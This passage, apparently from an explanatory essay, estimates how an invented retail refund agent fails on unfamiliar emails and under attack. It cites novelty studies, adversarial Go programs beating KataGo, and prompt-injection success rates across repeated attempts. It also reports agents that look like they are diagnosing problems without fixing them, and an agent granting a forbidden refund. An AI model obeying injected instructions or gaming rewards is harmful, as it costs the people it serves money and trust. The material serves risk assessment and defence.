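Emails also arrive in clusters. A faulty batch of lamps might generate twelve emails about the same new fault in one afternoon. That type wouldn't count as a one-off, even though the retailer encountered the underlying event only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be too low. Eriksson observes that butterflies cluster too, so days are more plausibly independent than individual specimens. The retailer can check for clusters by counting the types that occurred on only one day. If there are 90 of these instead of 40, many of the types that seemed familiar came from single events.

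Clustering also affects when the new cases arrive. An average of 400 a month could mean about 13 a day, or very few for weeks and then 300 at once. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman makes this point about robotaxis in a power cut. Even if 98% of vehicles handle the outage, 20 in a fleet of 1,000 would be in trouble at the same time.

A more basic difficulty is that the environment changes. The retailer may start selling furniture, or its courier may go on strike, and customers will then send emails that could not have appeared in the sample. In an unchanging environment, the share of new cases has to fall on average as the record grows. If it levels off or rises, either the environment is changing or the tail is very heavy. How often a new type recurs helps to distinguish the two. A type that was absent from thousands of emails and then appears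 30 times in May almost certainly reflects a change, while a heavy tail produces types that appear only once.

Web searches show that a system can keep receiving new inputs for years. Google receives billions of searches a day and says that 15% of them are new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the figure was 25% in 2007 and has stayed at 15% since 2013. If the figure refers to exact wording, many of the new searches presumably ask for familiar things in unfamiliar words. But some must concern events and products that didn't exist the day before, which no earlier sample could have contained.

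Deploying the agent can change what people write. Once customers realise that software is making the decisions, some may write shorter emails, paste in text from their own AI assistants, or try requests they would be embarrassed to put to a person. This won't show up in the original sample, because those customers were writing to staff. If staff continue to answer a random part of the inbox after the launch, the retailer can compare the emails they receive with those sent to the agent. More new types of email in the agent's share alone would suggest that the agent is the cause, while a rise in both would suggest a broader change.

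Finally, the sample may have missed part of the environment. At 10,000 emails a month, 1,000 consecutive emails cover about three days. They would contain no Christmas returns unless those days fell around Christmas, and nothing from a country where the shop opens next year. No calculation on the counts would reveal this gap, because an estimate from three days in March can be accurate for March without being accurate for the rest of the year. To find such gaps, the retailer should list the dates and places of the sampled emails next to those where the agent will work.

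If the sample spans several sites or seasons, the retailer can measure how much a missing one would matter. It leaves out all the emails from one country, makes the estimate from the rest, and calculates what percentage of the omitted emails are of new types. If the estimate is 4% but 15% of the omitted emails are of new types, then 4% is a fair forecast for countries already in the sample but far too low for a new country.

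## Testing how much unfamiliar situations lower performance

The sample of emails suggested that about 4% of the inbox, or 400 emails a month, will be of types new to the invented refund agent. To turn that novelty rate into a number of errors, the retailer also needs to know how often the agent gets such emails wrong. Suppose it handles 99% of familiar emails correctly but only 70% of new ones. Then

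errors per month = 9,600 × 1% + 400 × 30% = 96 + 120 = 216

The original test implied 100 errors. Only one email in 25 is of a new type, but those emails cause more than half of the errors. If the error rate on familiar emails is instead the reweighted 2.3%, the total would be about 341.

The 70% is the hard number to get, because nobody can test an agent on emails that don't exist yet. Researchers can instead create unfamiliar situations on purpose and measure how far performance falls. They have done this with game-playing programs and, more recently, language-model agents.

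### The SAIL-ON experiments

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) had one group of teams invent novelties and another build agents to cope with them. The groups had to be separate because developers who know what change is coming can prepare for it, and a good score might then reflect only that preparation.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes such a test in Monopoly. An agent plays a long series of games against three opponents that never adapt. At a point its developers don't know, the evaluators change something about the game and keep the change for the rest of the series. The agent can't go offline to retrain. The evaluators compare the share of games it wins before and after the change. They also look at the last games separately, since an agent may need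 a few games to adjust.

The evaluators had 45 to 50 novelties, and whether each one mattered depended on small details. A Monopoly player has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If the evaluators repaint Boardwalk lime green, it becomes its own colour group, and whoever buys it can start building at once. If they also repaint Park Place, the other property in Boardwalk's original group, the game is effectively unchanged.

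A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels to cover many sorts of change. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built an example of each level in a clone of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. They tested 47 people and 11 programs on these examples. The table gives pass rates after people had two game levels to adapt and programs had 20. Its numbering follows Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*.

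| Level | What is new | Example | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | A pig or block in a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| 2. Agents | Things that act | A fan that blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | An existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The slingshot moves from the left to the right | 97% | 0% |
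| 5. Interactions | How things affect each other | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | Gravity reverses | 92% | 3% |
| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to do | The updraught pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent brings about | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

Chadwick and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't necessarily harder to handle, and these results are consistent with that. People found the moved slingshot trivial, but no program passed any later game level with it. Gamage and colleagues explain that even the adaptive programs relied on a ready-made planner for the birds' flight, which they could not adjust to the new layout or to reversed gravity. A program that fired at random did best of the 11 when gravity was reversed.

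The hierarchy is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a scale. For the refund agent, a new product line would be a novel object, a change in consumer law would be a novel rule, and a courier strike would be a novel event. The retailer could ask what the agent would do at each of the eight levels.

A novelty in SAIL-ON persists for dozens of games, so an agent has many chances to learn from it, but a new type of email in the inbox may never recur. For one-off types, the success rate immediately after the change is the better guide. The later rate matters for lasting changes, such as a new courier, but only if the agent keeps a record of past cases or the staff update its instructions.

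### Whether experts can tell which changes will be hard

The SAIL-ON teams usually labelled their novelties easy, medium or hard. In an example from Chadwick and colleagues, an agent flies a fighter jet against missiles whose range has increased to around 50 km in the easy version, 55 km in the medium one and 60 km in the hard one. If such labels predicted performance, the retailer could ask experienced staff to rate the difficulty of new types of email, and would need much less testing.

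Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report how their Monopoly agent did in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation. Class novelties added new kinds of object or action, attribute novelties changed things like rents, and representation novelties changed things like the order of properties on the board. The table gives the agent's win rate, with the best competitor's in brackets. Without novelty, the agent won 76% of games and the best competitor won 64%.

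| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 71% (58%) | 65% (62%) | 29% (43%) |
| Attribute | 70% (62%) | 94% (69%) | 62% (46%) |
| Representation | 75% (58%) | 78% (51%) | 82% (68%) |

The main agent's results matched the difficulty labels for class novelties, but for representation novelties they were the reverse of the labeled order. The agent also won far more games with medium attribute novelties than with no novelty, so a change can make a task easier.

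Each row allows three comparisons per agent, or 18 in total. The harder label had the lower win rate in 10 of them, compared with an average of nine from guessing. The labels predicted the worst case somewhat better. "Hard" had the lowest win rate in four of the six sequences, compared with an average of two from guessing. This is a small test. Both agents faced the same categories of novelty, and the best competitor may not have been the same team in every cell.

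It is also somewhat unclear what the labels meant. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), they covered both detecting a novelty and coping with it, while Doctor and colleagues later mention only coping. The detection results don't follow the labels either, since the agent correctly detected 40% of easy class novelties and 48% of hard ones. The agent also didn't need to detect a change to play well. It detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties but won 82% of its games in that category.

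The agent's design probably explains that last figure. Before each move, the agent recalculates the value of its options from the current prices, rents and positions, so the calculation still works when the board is shuffled. The labelers could judge how different the board looked, but not which of its features each agent needed to stay the same.

### Calculating the difficulty in advance

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to replace judgement with a calculation, again in the Angry Birds clone. They let 50 agents fire at random, with and without a novelty, and collected the sequences of shots that happened to pass a level. The idea is that a novelty is difficult if it removes many of the old solutions or moves them far away. For solutions with a given number of shots,

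distance = [(solutions before − solutions after) + sum of shifts] / size of the larger set

A shift is the distance between a solution from before the change and the nearest one from after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If random agents find 100 solutions before a change and 50 after it, and the 50 pairs differ by 0.2 on average, the distance is

(50 + 50 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.6

The measure combines the distances for solutions of different lengths. A negative value means the novelty created more solutions than it removed. Nikonova and colleagues called a novelty easy at 0 or below, medium up to 0.3 and hard above that. They then ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each of 12 novelties.

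| Novelty | Distance | Predicted difficulty | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | Hard | −35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | Hard | −13 |
| 3 | −0.15 | Easy | +20 |
| 4 | −0.16 | Easy | −5 |
| 5 | 0.26 | Medium | −7 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Medium | −9 |
| 7 | 0.22 | Medium | −19 |
| 8 | −0.10 | Easy | −13 |
| 9 | 0.28 | Medium | −17 |
| 10 | 0.43 | Hard | −10 |
| 11 | 0.23 | Medium | −2 |
| 12 | −0.03 | Easy | −7 |

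The correlation between distance, which is measured using only random play, and change in pass rate is about −0.70, but most of it comes from novelties 1 and 3, the two extremes. Without them, the correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten data points. The average loss among the remaining novelties is 8 points for easy ones, 11 for medium ones and 12 for hard ones. So the measure seems able to flag a very large drop or gain in pass rate, but it is little help in predicting the changes in between.

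The measure also has a more basic limitation, because it gives every agent the same difficulty score. Nikonova and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the agent. But when Gamage and colleagues moved the slingshot, people passed 97% of levels and programs passed none, and no single difficulty score could have predicted both results.

The calculation would be nearly useless for the refund agent anyway, because an agent that chose at random between paying and refusing would be right about half the time on any email, however strange.

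### Breaking the agent's own assumptions

Singh and colleagues, whose altered computer tasks came up earlier, start from what an agent actually relies on. Their pipeline is called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), and it uses GPT-5.5 at every step:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times by typing commands into a terminal. If it never succeeds, the task is dropped from the pool.
2. It reads the records of those attempts and lists what the solutions took for granted. This includes which files would be there, which tools would work, what the agent had permission to do and how the system would respond.
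3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions, and builds the most promising ones. The instructions and the success criterion stay the same, and the instructions don't mention the change.
4. It writes a new solution that works in the altered environment.

An altered task has to pass several checks. The new solution must succeed and the original reference solution must fail. GPT-5.5 must then solve the altered task at least once in eight fresh attempts, without being told what changed. Finally, the pipeline reviews these attempts and rejects the task if GPT-5.5 ever succeeded without adapting to the change or tried to cheat.

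In one example, an agent has to count the lines containing words such as ERROR in some log files. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, with an extra byte between letters, so an ordinary search returns zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and got the right counts. In a run of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the agent also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words weren't there.

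The refund agent could face something similar if the order database started listing prices in cents. An agent that still read them as dollars would try to refund $2,000 for a $20 lamp, and no error message would appear until the payment cap blocked the refund.

Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 345 pairs of original and altered tasks drawn from three collections. The table gives the adaptation gap in percentage points, with the success rates on the original and altered tasks in brackets.

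| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0% → 74.5%) | 21.5 (93.2% → 71.7%) | 9.1 (88.8% → 79.7%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5% → 61.9%) | 25.5 (65.0% → 39.5%) | 29.3 (75.9% → 46.6%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7% → 74.7%) | 25.3 (83.6% → 58.3%) | 12.4 (73.8% → 61.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4% → 74.2%) | 20.8 (70.2% → 49.3%) | 12.0 (66.0% → 54.0%) |
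| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6% → 29.4%) | 35.1 (52.7% → 17.6%) | 14.7 (28.0% → 13.3%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9% → 35.5%) | 31.7 (48.3% → 16.6%) | 23.4 (40.0% → 16.6%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5% → 23.6%) | 22.1 (32.4% → 10.3%) | 14.3 (21.1% → 6.9%) |

Every model did worse on every collection, by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points on average.

These gaps don't estimate what a typical unfamiliar situation costs, because Singh and colleagues selected the changes to matter, while many real novelties are harmless. Suppose that only a quarter of the 400 new emails break an assumption the refund agent relies on, and that it gets 30% of those wrong and 1% of the others. The new types then cause

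100 × 30% + 300 × 1% = 33

errors a month instead of 120. The selection also worked in the other direction, since the pipeline discarded any change that GPT-5.5 never managed to overcome. Some real changes will be that bad.

The changes are at least fairly realistic. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, although it had designed the changes itself.

### Why a good ordinary score is not enough

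With only seven models tested, there is no strong evidence that models with higher scores on ordinary tasks lose less when something changes. The correlation between the original score and the gap is −0.69 on Endless Terminals, −0.36 on TB-Lite and −0.08 on Terminal-Bench 2.

Part of the reason is that Mistral-Large-3 solved only 21.1% of the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, so it could not lose more than 21.1 points. Relative to their original scores, the three weakest models lost more (51% to 68%) than the other four (10% to 39%). Original scores also correlate strongly with scores on the altered tasks (0.92 or more), so a retailer that knows nothing else should still pick the model with the higher ordinary score.

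But among good models, the ordinary score can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks and lost to it by twelve on the altered ones. And the retailer can't tell from a correlation across models, even a strong one, how much its own agent's performance will drop.

Ordinary tasks rarely call for the skills that determine how much an agent's performance drops in unfamiliar situations. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on altered Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in around 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully changed its approach in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 identified the cause in 55.3% and successfully changed its approach in 47.1%, and it tried the failed approach again at least once in 41%.

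The reasoning budget also affects how much performance drops. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's budget from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but on the originals only from 85.4% to 94.5%. A retailer that cut the reasoning budget to save money might see little difference on form requests and a large one on unfamiliar emails. More reasoning didn't always help, though, as Kimi-2.6 did best on altered tasks at a medium setting.

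### What disclosure and training recovered

Singh and colleagues also told the models exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. On Endless Terminals, this closed 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. So most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change while working, and the rest from tasks that remained difficult even when the model knew what had changed.

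This suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell the agent the same day if the courier goes on strike or the database changes its price format. If staff could warn the refund agent about every new type and recovered the same share of its 29-point gap, its success rate on those types would rise from 70% to about 91%, and the 120 errors would fall to about 37. That is the best case, because staff can only warn the agent about changes they have noticed.

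Training also helped if it included altered environments. After training on ordinary terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 56.9% of original Endless Terminals tasks, up from 36.3%. Its success on altered tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap grew from 29 to 46 percentage points. When half of the training tasks were altered, success on altered tasks reached 29.5% with no loss on the originals. It reached 37.9% when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

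Rewarding behaviour that looked right was less reliable. Under one reward scheme, the model followed 88.2% of failures with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%, but its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. An assessor should therefore measure whether an agent recovers, since it can appear to investigate a problem without solving it.

It is unclear how far such training generalises, because the same pipeline produced the altered tasks for both training and testing. On altered versions of tasks from TB-Lite, which comes from another source, training with altered tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

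### Results on newer models

Newer models still have this problem. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a series of cases in settings such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the model chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined which was best. The model could test the rule on cases it designed itself. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one of the old ones, and a third began to count in the opposite direction.

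On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Six of the eight models had learned enough for their scores to fall measurably, and those scores dropped by an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Wang and colleagues asked the models to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36% of the relevant episodes, a model gave the same description both times. Models were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one had reversed. For the refund agent, a reversal might be a policy change that makes opened packaging count in favour of a refund instead of against it. Forcing the models to run more tests didn't help, which suggests they were choosing uninformative ones.

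In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on office work and on tasks that use several software tools. They changed one of the agent's inputs at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error. One of their motivating examples is a customer-service agent that grants a forbidden refund because its policy document is out of date.

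On average, the models lost 22% of their original score on the office work and 26% on the software tasks. Two models that both originally scored 64 on the office work lost 15.5% and 43.1% of that score. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but the overall relationship between capability and robustness was too weak to be statistically significant with ten models.

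Robustness on one set of tasks also poorly predicted robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% on the office work, the least of any model, but 28.1% on the software tasks. The retailer therefore can't use a published robustness ranking to judge how robust an agent will be when handling refunds.

Changes that cause no visible error seem especially dangerous. Giving a tool a false description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran, so the agent had no sign that the description was wrong.

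Robots show a similar contrast between changes in how things look and changes in how they work. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated task with a stove and a coffee pot despite seven kinds of variation, including new lighting, camera angles and object positions. But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that, without demonstrations, the same model struggles to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate. An assessor who varied only the lighting could greatly overestimate how well the model handles unfamiliar situations.

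### Getting a figure for the refund agent

The retailer can't get the 70% in its forecast from any of these studies, but it can estimate the figure roughly from its own emails. Its sample of 1,000 included 40 whose type occurred only once. Those 40 gave the novelty rate, and they are also the best available examples of new types. Staff have already answered them, so the retailer can run the agent on all 40 and compare its decisions with theirs.

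If the agent got 12 wrong, its estimated error rate on new types would be 30%. With only 40 emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Adding the 96 errors on familiar emails gives a total of about 170 to 280 errors a month. The whole range is well above 100.

The 40 emails include only the kinds of novelty that were already arriving when staff took the sample. To test changes that haven't happened yet, such as a new price format or a revised returns policy, the retailer can use AGNI's method, which is to take requests that the agent decided correctly, list the assumptions behind each decision, and break one at a time. Staff should confirm that each altered request still has a right answer that the agent could find. The retailer should report these results separately, because it chose the changes for their effect and doesn't know how often they will occur.

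Developers should use the agent's mistakes on the 40 emails to improve it. Those emails will then no longer be unfamiliar to the agent, so the retailer will need new ones to test whether it has become better at handling surprises.

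## Allowing for people who try to make the system fail

The forecasts so far assume that nobody chooses emails to exploit the agent's weaknesses. That is reasonable for emails prompted by courier strikes or new product lines, but someone who wants money from the hypothetical refund agent will look for requests it gets wrong. Suppose only one in a million possible emails would cause the agent to make a large wrongful payout. Ordinary customers might never send such an email, but an attacker who finds one can send it again the next day from another address and tell other people about it.

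An ordinary test measures the earlier sum of *f* × *p* for a typical mixture of cases. An attacker changes the mixture by picking a kind of case with a high *p* and making it common. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, which depends on the worst case they can find with the time and money they have.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go shows this clearly because its rules are fixed and an opponent can only place a stone or pass, so a change of environment can't explain the failures. KataGo, the strongest public Go program of its time, plays far better than any human when it searches ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies.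 Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture, so its confidence was no use as a warning.

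KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. Few AI agents get this much ordinary use before someone relies on them, yet that use did not reveal a strategy that beats KataGo almost every time.

After the discovery, people could use the strategy without a computer. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, but in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

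### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary eventually stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table gives some of the results, which come from several adversaries.

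| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

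The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the adversary that won 65% of its games won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the adversaries that won 91% and 81% of their games each took no more than about 6% of the computing power used to train the program they beat.

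Defending against a known attack was even easier, so a fixed set of attacks is a poor test. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and anyone who tested it only against that adversary would have concluded that the problem was solved.

How far this carries over to other systems is debatable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their adversary also needed a copy of KataGo to practise on and more than 2,200 days of processor time, and few people would use that much computing to defraud one retailer. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be easier to defend than most settings, because the program is so strong and its opponents have so few legal moves. By contrast, someone writing an email can put anything in it. The Go results don't show how often attacks on an inbox would succeed, but they do show that a closed environment can't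 be assumed safe when someone in it is hostile.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose the refund agent receives 200 hostile messages a month on top of the 10,000 ordinary ones, and each has a 0.5% chance of extracting a large payout. Then

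1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

and the average number of successes is 200 × 0.5%, or one a month. The retailer's tolerable rate allowed one every ten months, so the hostile messages alone would exceed it about tenfold, although they make up only 2% of the inbox.

The retailer has no good way to know that there will be 200 hostile messages a month, but it can work out how many would use up the whole allowance. At a success rate of 0.5% per message, that number is 20, so the retailer only has to judge whether it will get more than 20. If it expects 200, it needs a success rate of at most 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 6,000 hostile test messages without a success, written by people at least as skilled as the real attackers.

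### Success by number of attempts

Most of the evidence about *p* for AI agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. Developers now publish some results by number of attempts. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rest come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

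| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from a competition | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, attacks from a competition | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
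| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 33% in 200 | 67% |

The formula is too pessimistic in every row, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 is an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, which is about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios.

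Something similar could be true of the refund agent's 0.5%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has a weakness that lets 10% of hostile messages through, and otherwise none succeed. The average is still 0.5% per message and one payout a month, but the chance of any payout in a month is now about 5% instead of 63%. If the weakness exists, the retailer should expect 20 large payouts in a month, or $100,000. The retailer needs separate test results for each scenario to tell the two situations apart.

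Attackers also differ a great deal in how many attempts they need. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge to attack an email assistant, counted how many attempts each team made before its first success. The average was 89, 159 or 506, depending on the defence. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but for the defence with an average of 89 it was 426. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded.

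A large collection of attacks may contain only a few ideas. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition and found 63 nearly identical attacks that had worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers had already removed exact copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If the retailer hires people to attack its agent, it should ask how many different approaches they tried as well as how many messages they sent.

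### Why the published rates keep changing

Newer models are much more resistant to attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against its successor. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released later, did better than any earlier Claude model on the benchmark of competition attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's rules.

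Some older tests are no longer informative. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that ten attempts with attacks selected from an earlier competition made most models break their rules in nearly all of 44 scenarios. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. OpenAI also found that the usual tests had become too easy for its latest models. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and its earlier models were highly vulnerable to it. As with Go, the score depends on whether the attacker can adapt. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

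The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7% when it used a web browser without extra safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browser attempts succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Attempts within a scenario are not independent, so it is safer to apply the rule of three to scenarios rather than to individual attempts, which gives an upper limit of 3/129, or 2.3% of similar scenarios. That limit holds only for attackers of the same skill who get ten tries.

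A model's general capability only weakly predicts how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success across the 13 models in their competition, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

### What the retailer can find out beforehand

The retailer can't count attackers before launch, but it can find out who will be able to reach the agent, what they could gain by making it fail, whether the agent reads untrusted text, how many tries people get, and whether they see the result.

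Anyone can write to the inbox, and Irrarázaval's public challenge drew 1,600 senders in three days. An attacker doesn't need to have heard of the retailer. As Anthropic points out, someone can send one hostile email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it works on. Having more senders may matter mainly because it raises the chance that one of them is skilled, since a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

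The evidence on how money affects the number of attempts is indirect. The 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes and attracted 1.8 million attempts, and the later one offered $40,000 and attracted 272,000. That is 10 to 15 cents of prize money per attempt, whereas a hostile email with a 0.5% chance of a $5,000 payout is worth $25 on average to its sender. The comparison is rough, because entering a competition is legal and probably fun, and neither competition tested how the number of attempts changes with the reward. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents, so some presumably expect to profit. Capping payouts at $500 would cut the average value of the email to at most $2.50.

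The evidence about untrusted text is better. In the 2025 competition, 27.1% of attacks hidden in outside data succeeded, compared with 5.7% of those made directly in the chat. For actions the agent was forbidden to take, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so differences between the attackers or scenarios may explain part of the gap. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's tests.

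The refund agent has to read emails, but the retailer can limit what those emails control. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker keeps rewriting its attacks until they get past the defence in use. The most robust defences restricted where the details of an action could come from, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. For example, the payment software could take the amount and bank account from the order record and ignore any that appear in an email.

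In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with some jumps when participants apparently found a method they could reuse. Attackers can easily evade a limit on messages per sender by using new addresses. Still, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice the attack.

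The clearest evidence that feedback helps attackers comes from Go. The original adversary won no games against the retrained KataGo, but after further practice against that version it won up to 92% of games. A person attacking the refund agent also gets feedback, because they can see whether the money arrives. The retailer could send the same brief refusal every time so that failed attempts reveal little about how close they came, but the attacker would still know when an attempt succeeded.

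These answers show that the inbox is more exposed than the form, but not how many attacks to expect. None of these studies tests whether such factors can predict that number.

### Test rates and real attacks

Attack success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the scenarios closest to the refund agent's work, where agents used tools for jobs such as e-commerce and finance, the average was 4.82%. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how often a single message can succeed, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

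Two features of the competition, however, make its published rates understate the risk for the refund agent. Participants had only one message to succeed, while a customer can keep replying after a refusal. Also, in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer hid what it had done, but the retailer would lose the money either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate.

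Irarrázaval's inbox is a rare example of attacks outside a formal test. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, whereas about 30 would have at the 0.5% rate of the most robust model in the competition. By the rule of three, the true rate for that agent and those senders was probably below 0.05%. Most senders tried only once and could not see what the agent was doing. The agent's job was also simpler, because it could refuse every request for a secret, while the refund agent has to pay some of the people who ask. If the refund agent did equally well against 200 similar messages a month, it would make at most 0.1 large wrongful payouts a month, the most the retailer can tolerate. Willison's warning about more sophisticated attackers would still apply.

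In Go, the laboratory result did carry over to public play. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo in testing, and the human expert won more than 90% on a public server, because the expert already knew a strategy that worked. For about three years before that, there had been no known attacks on KataGo.

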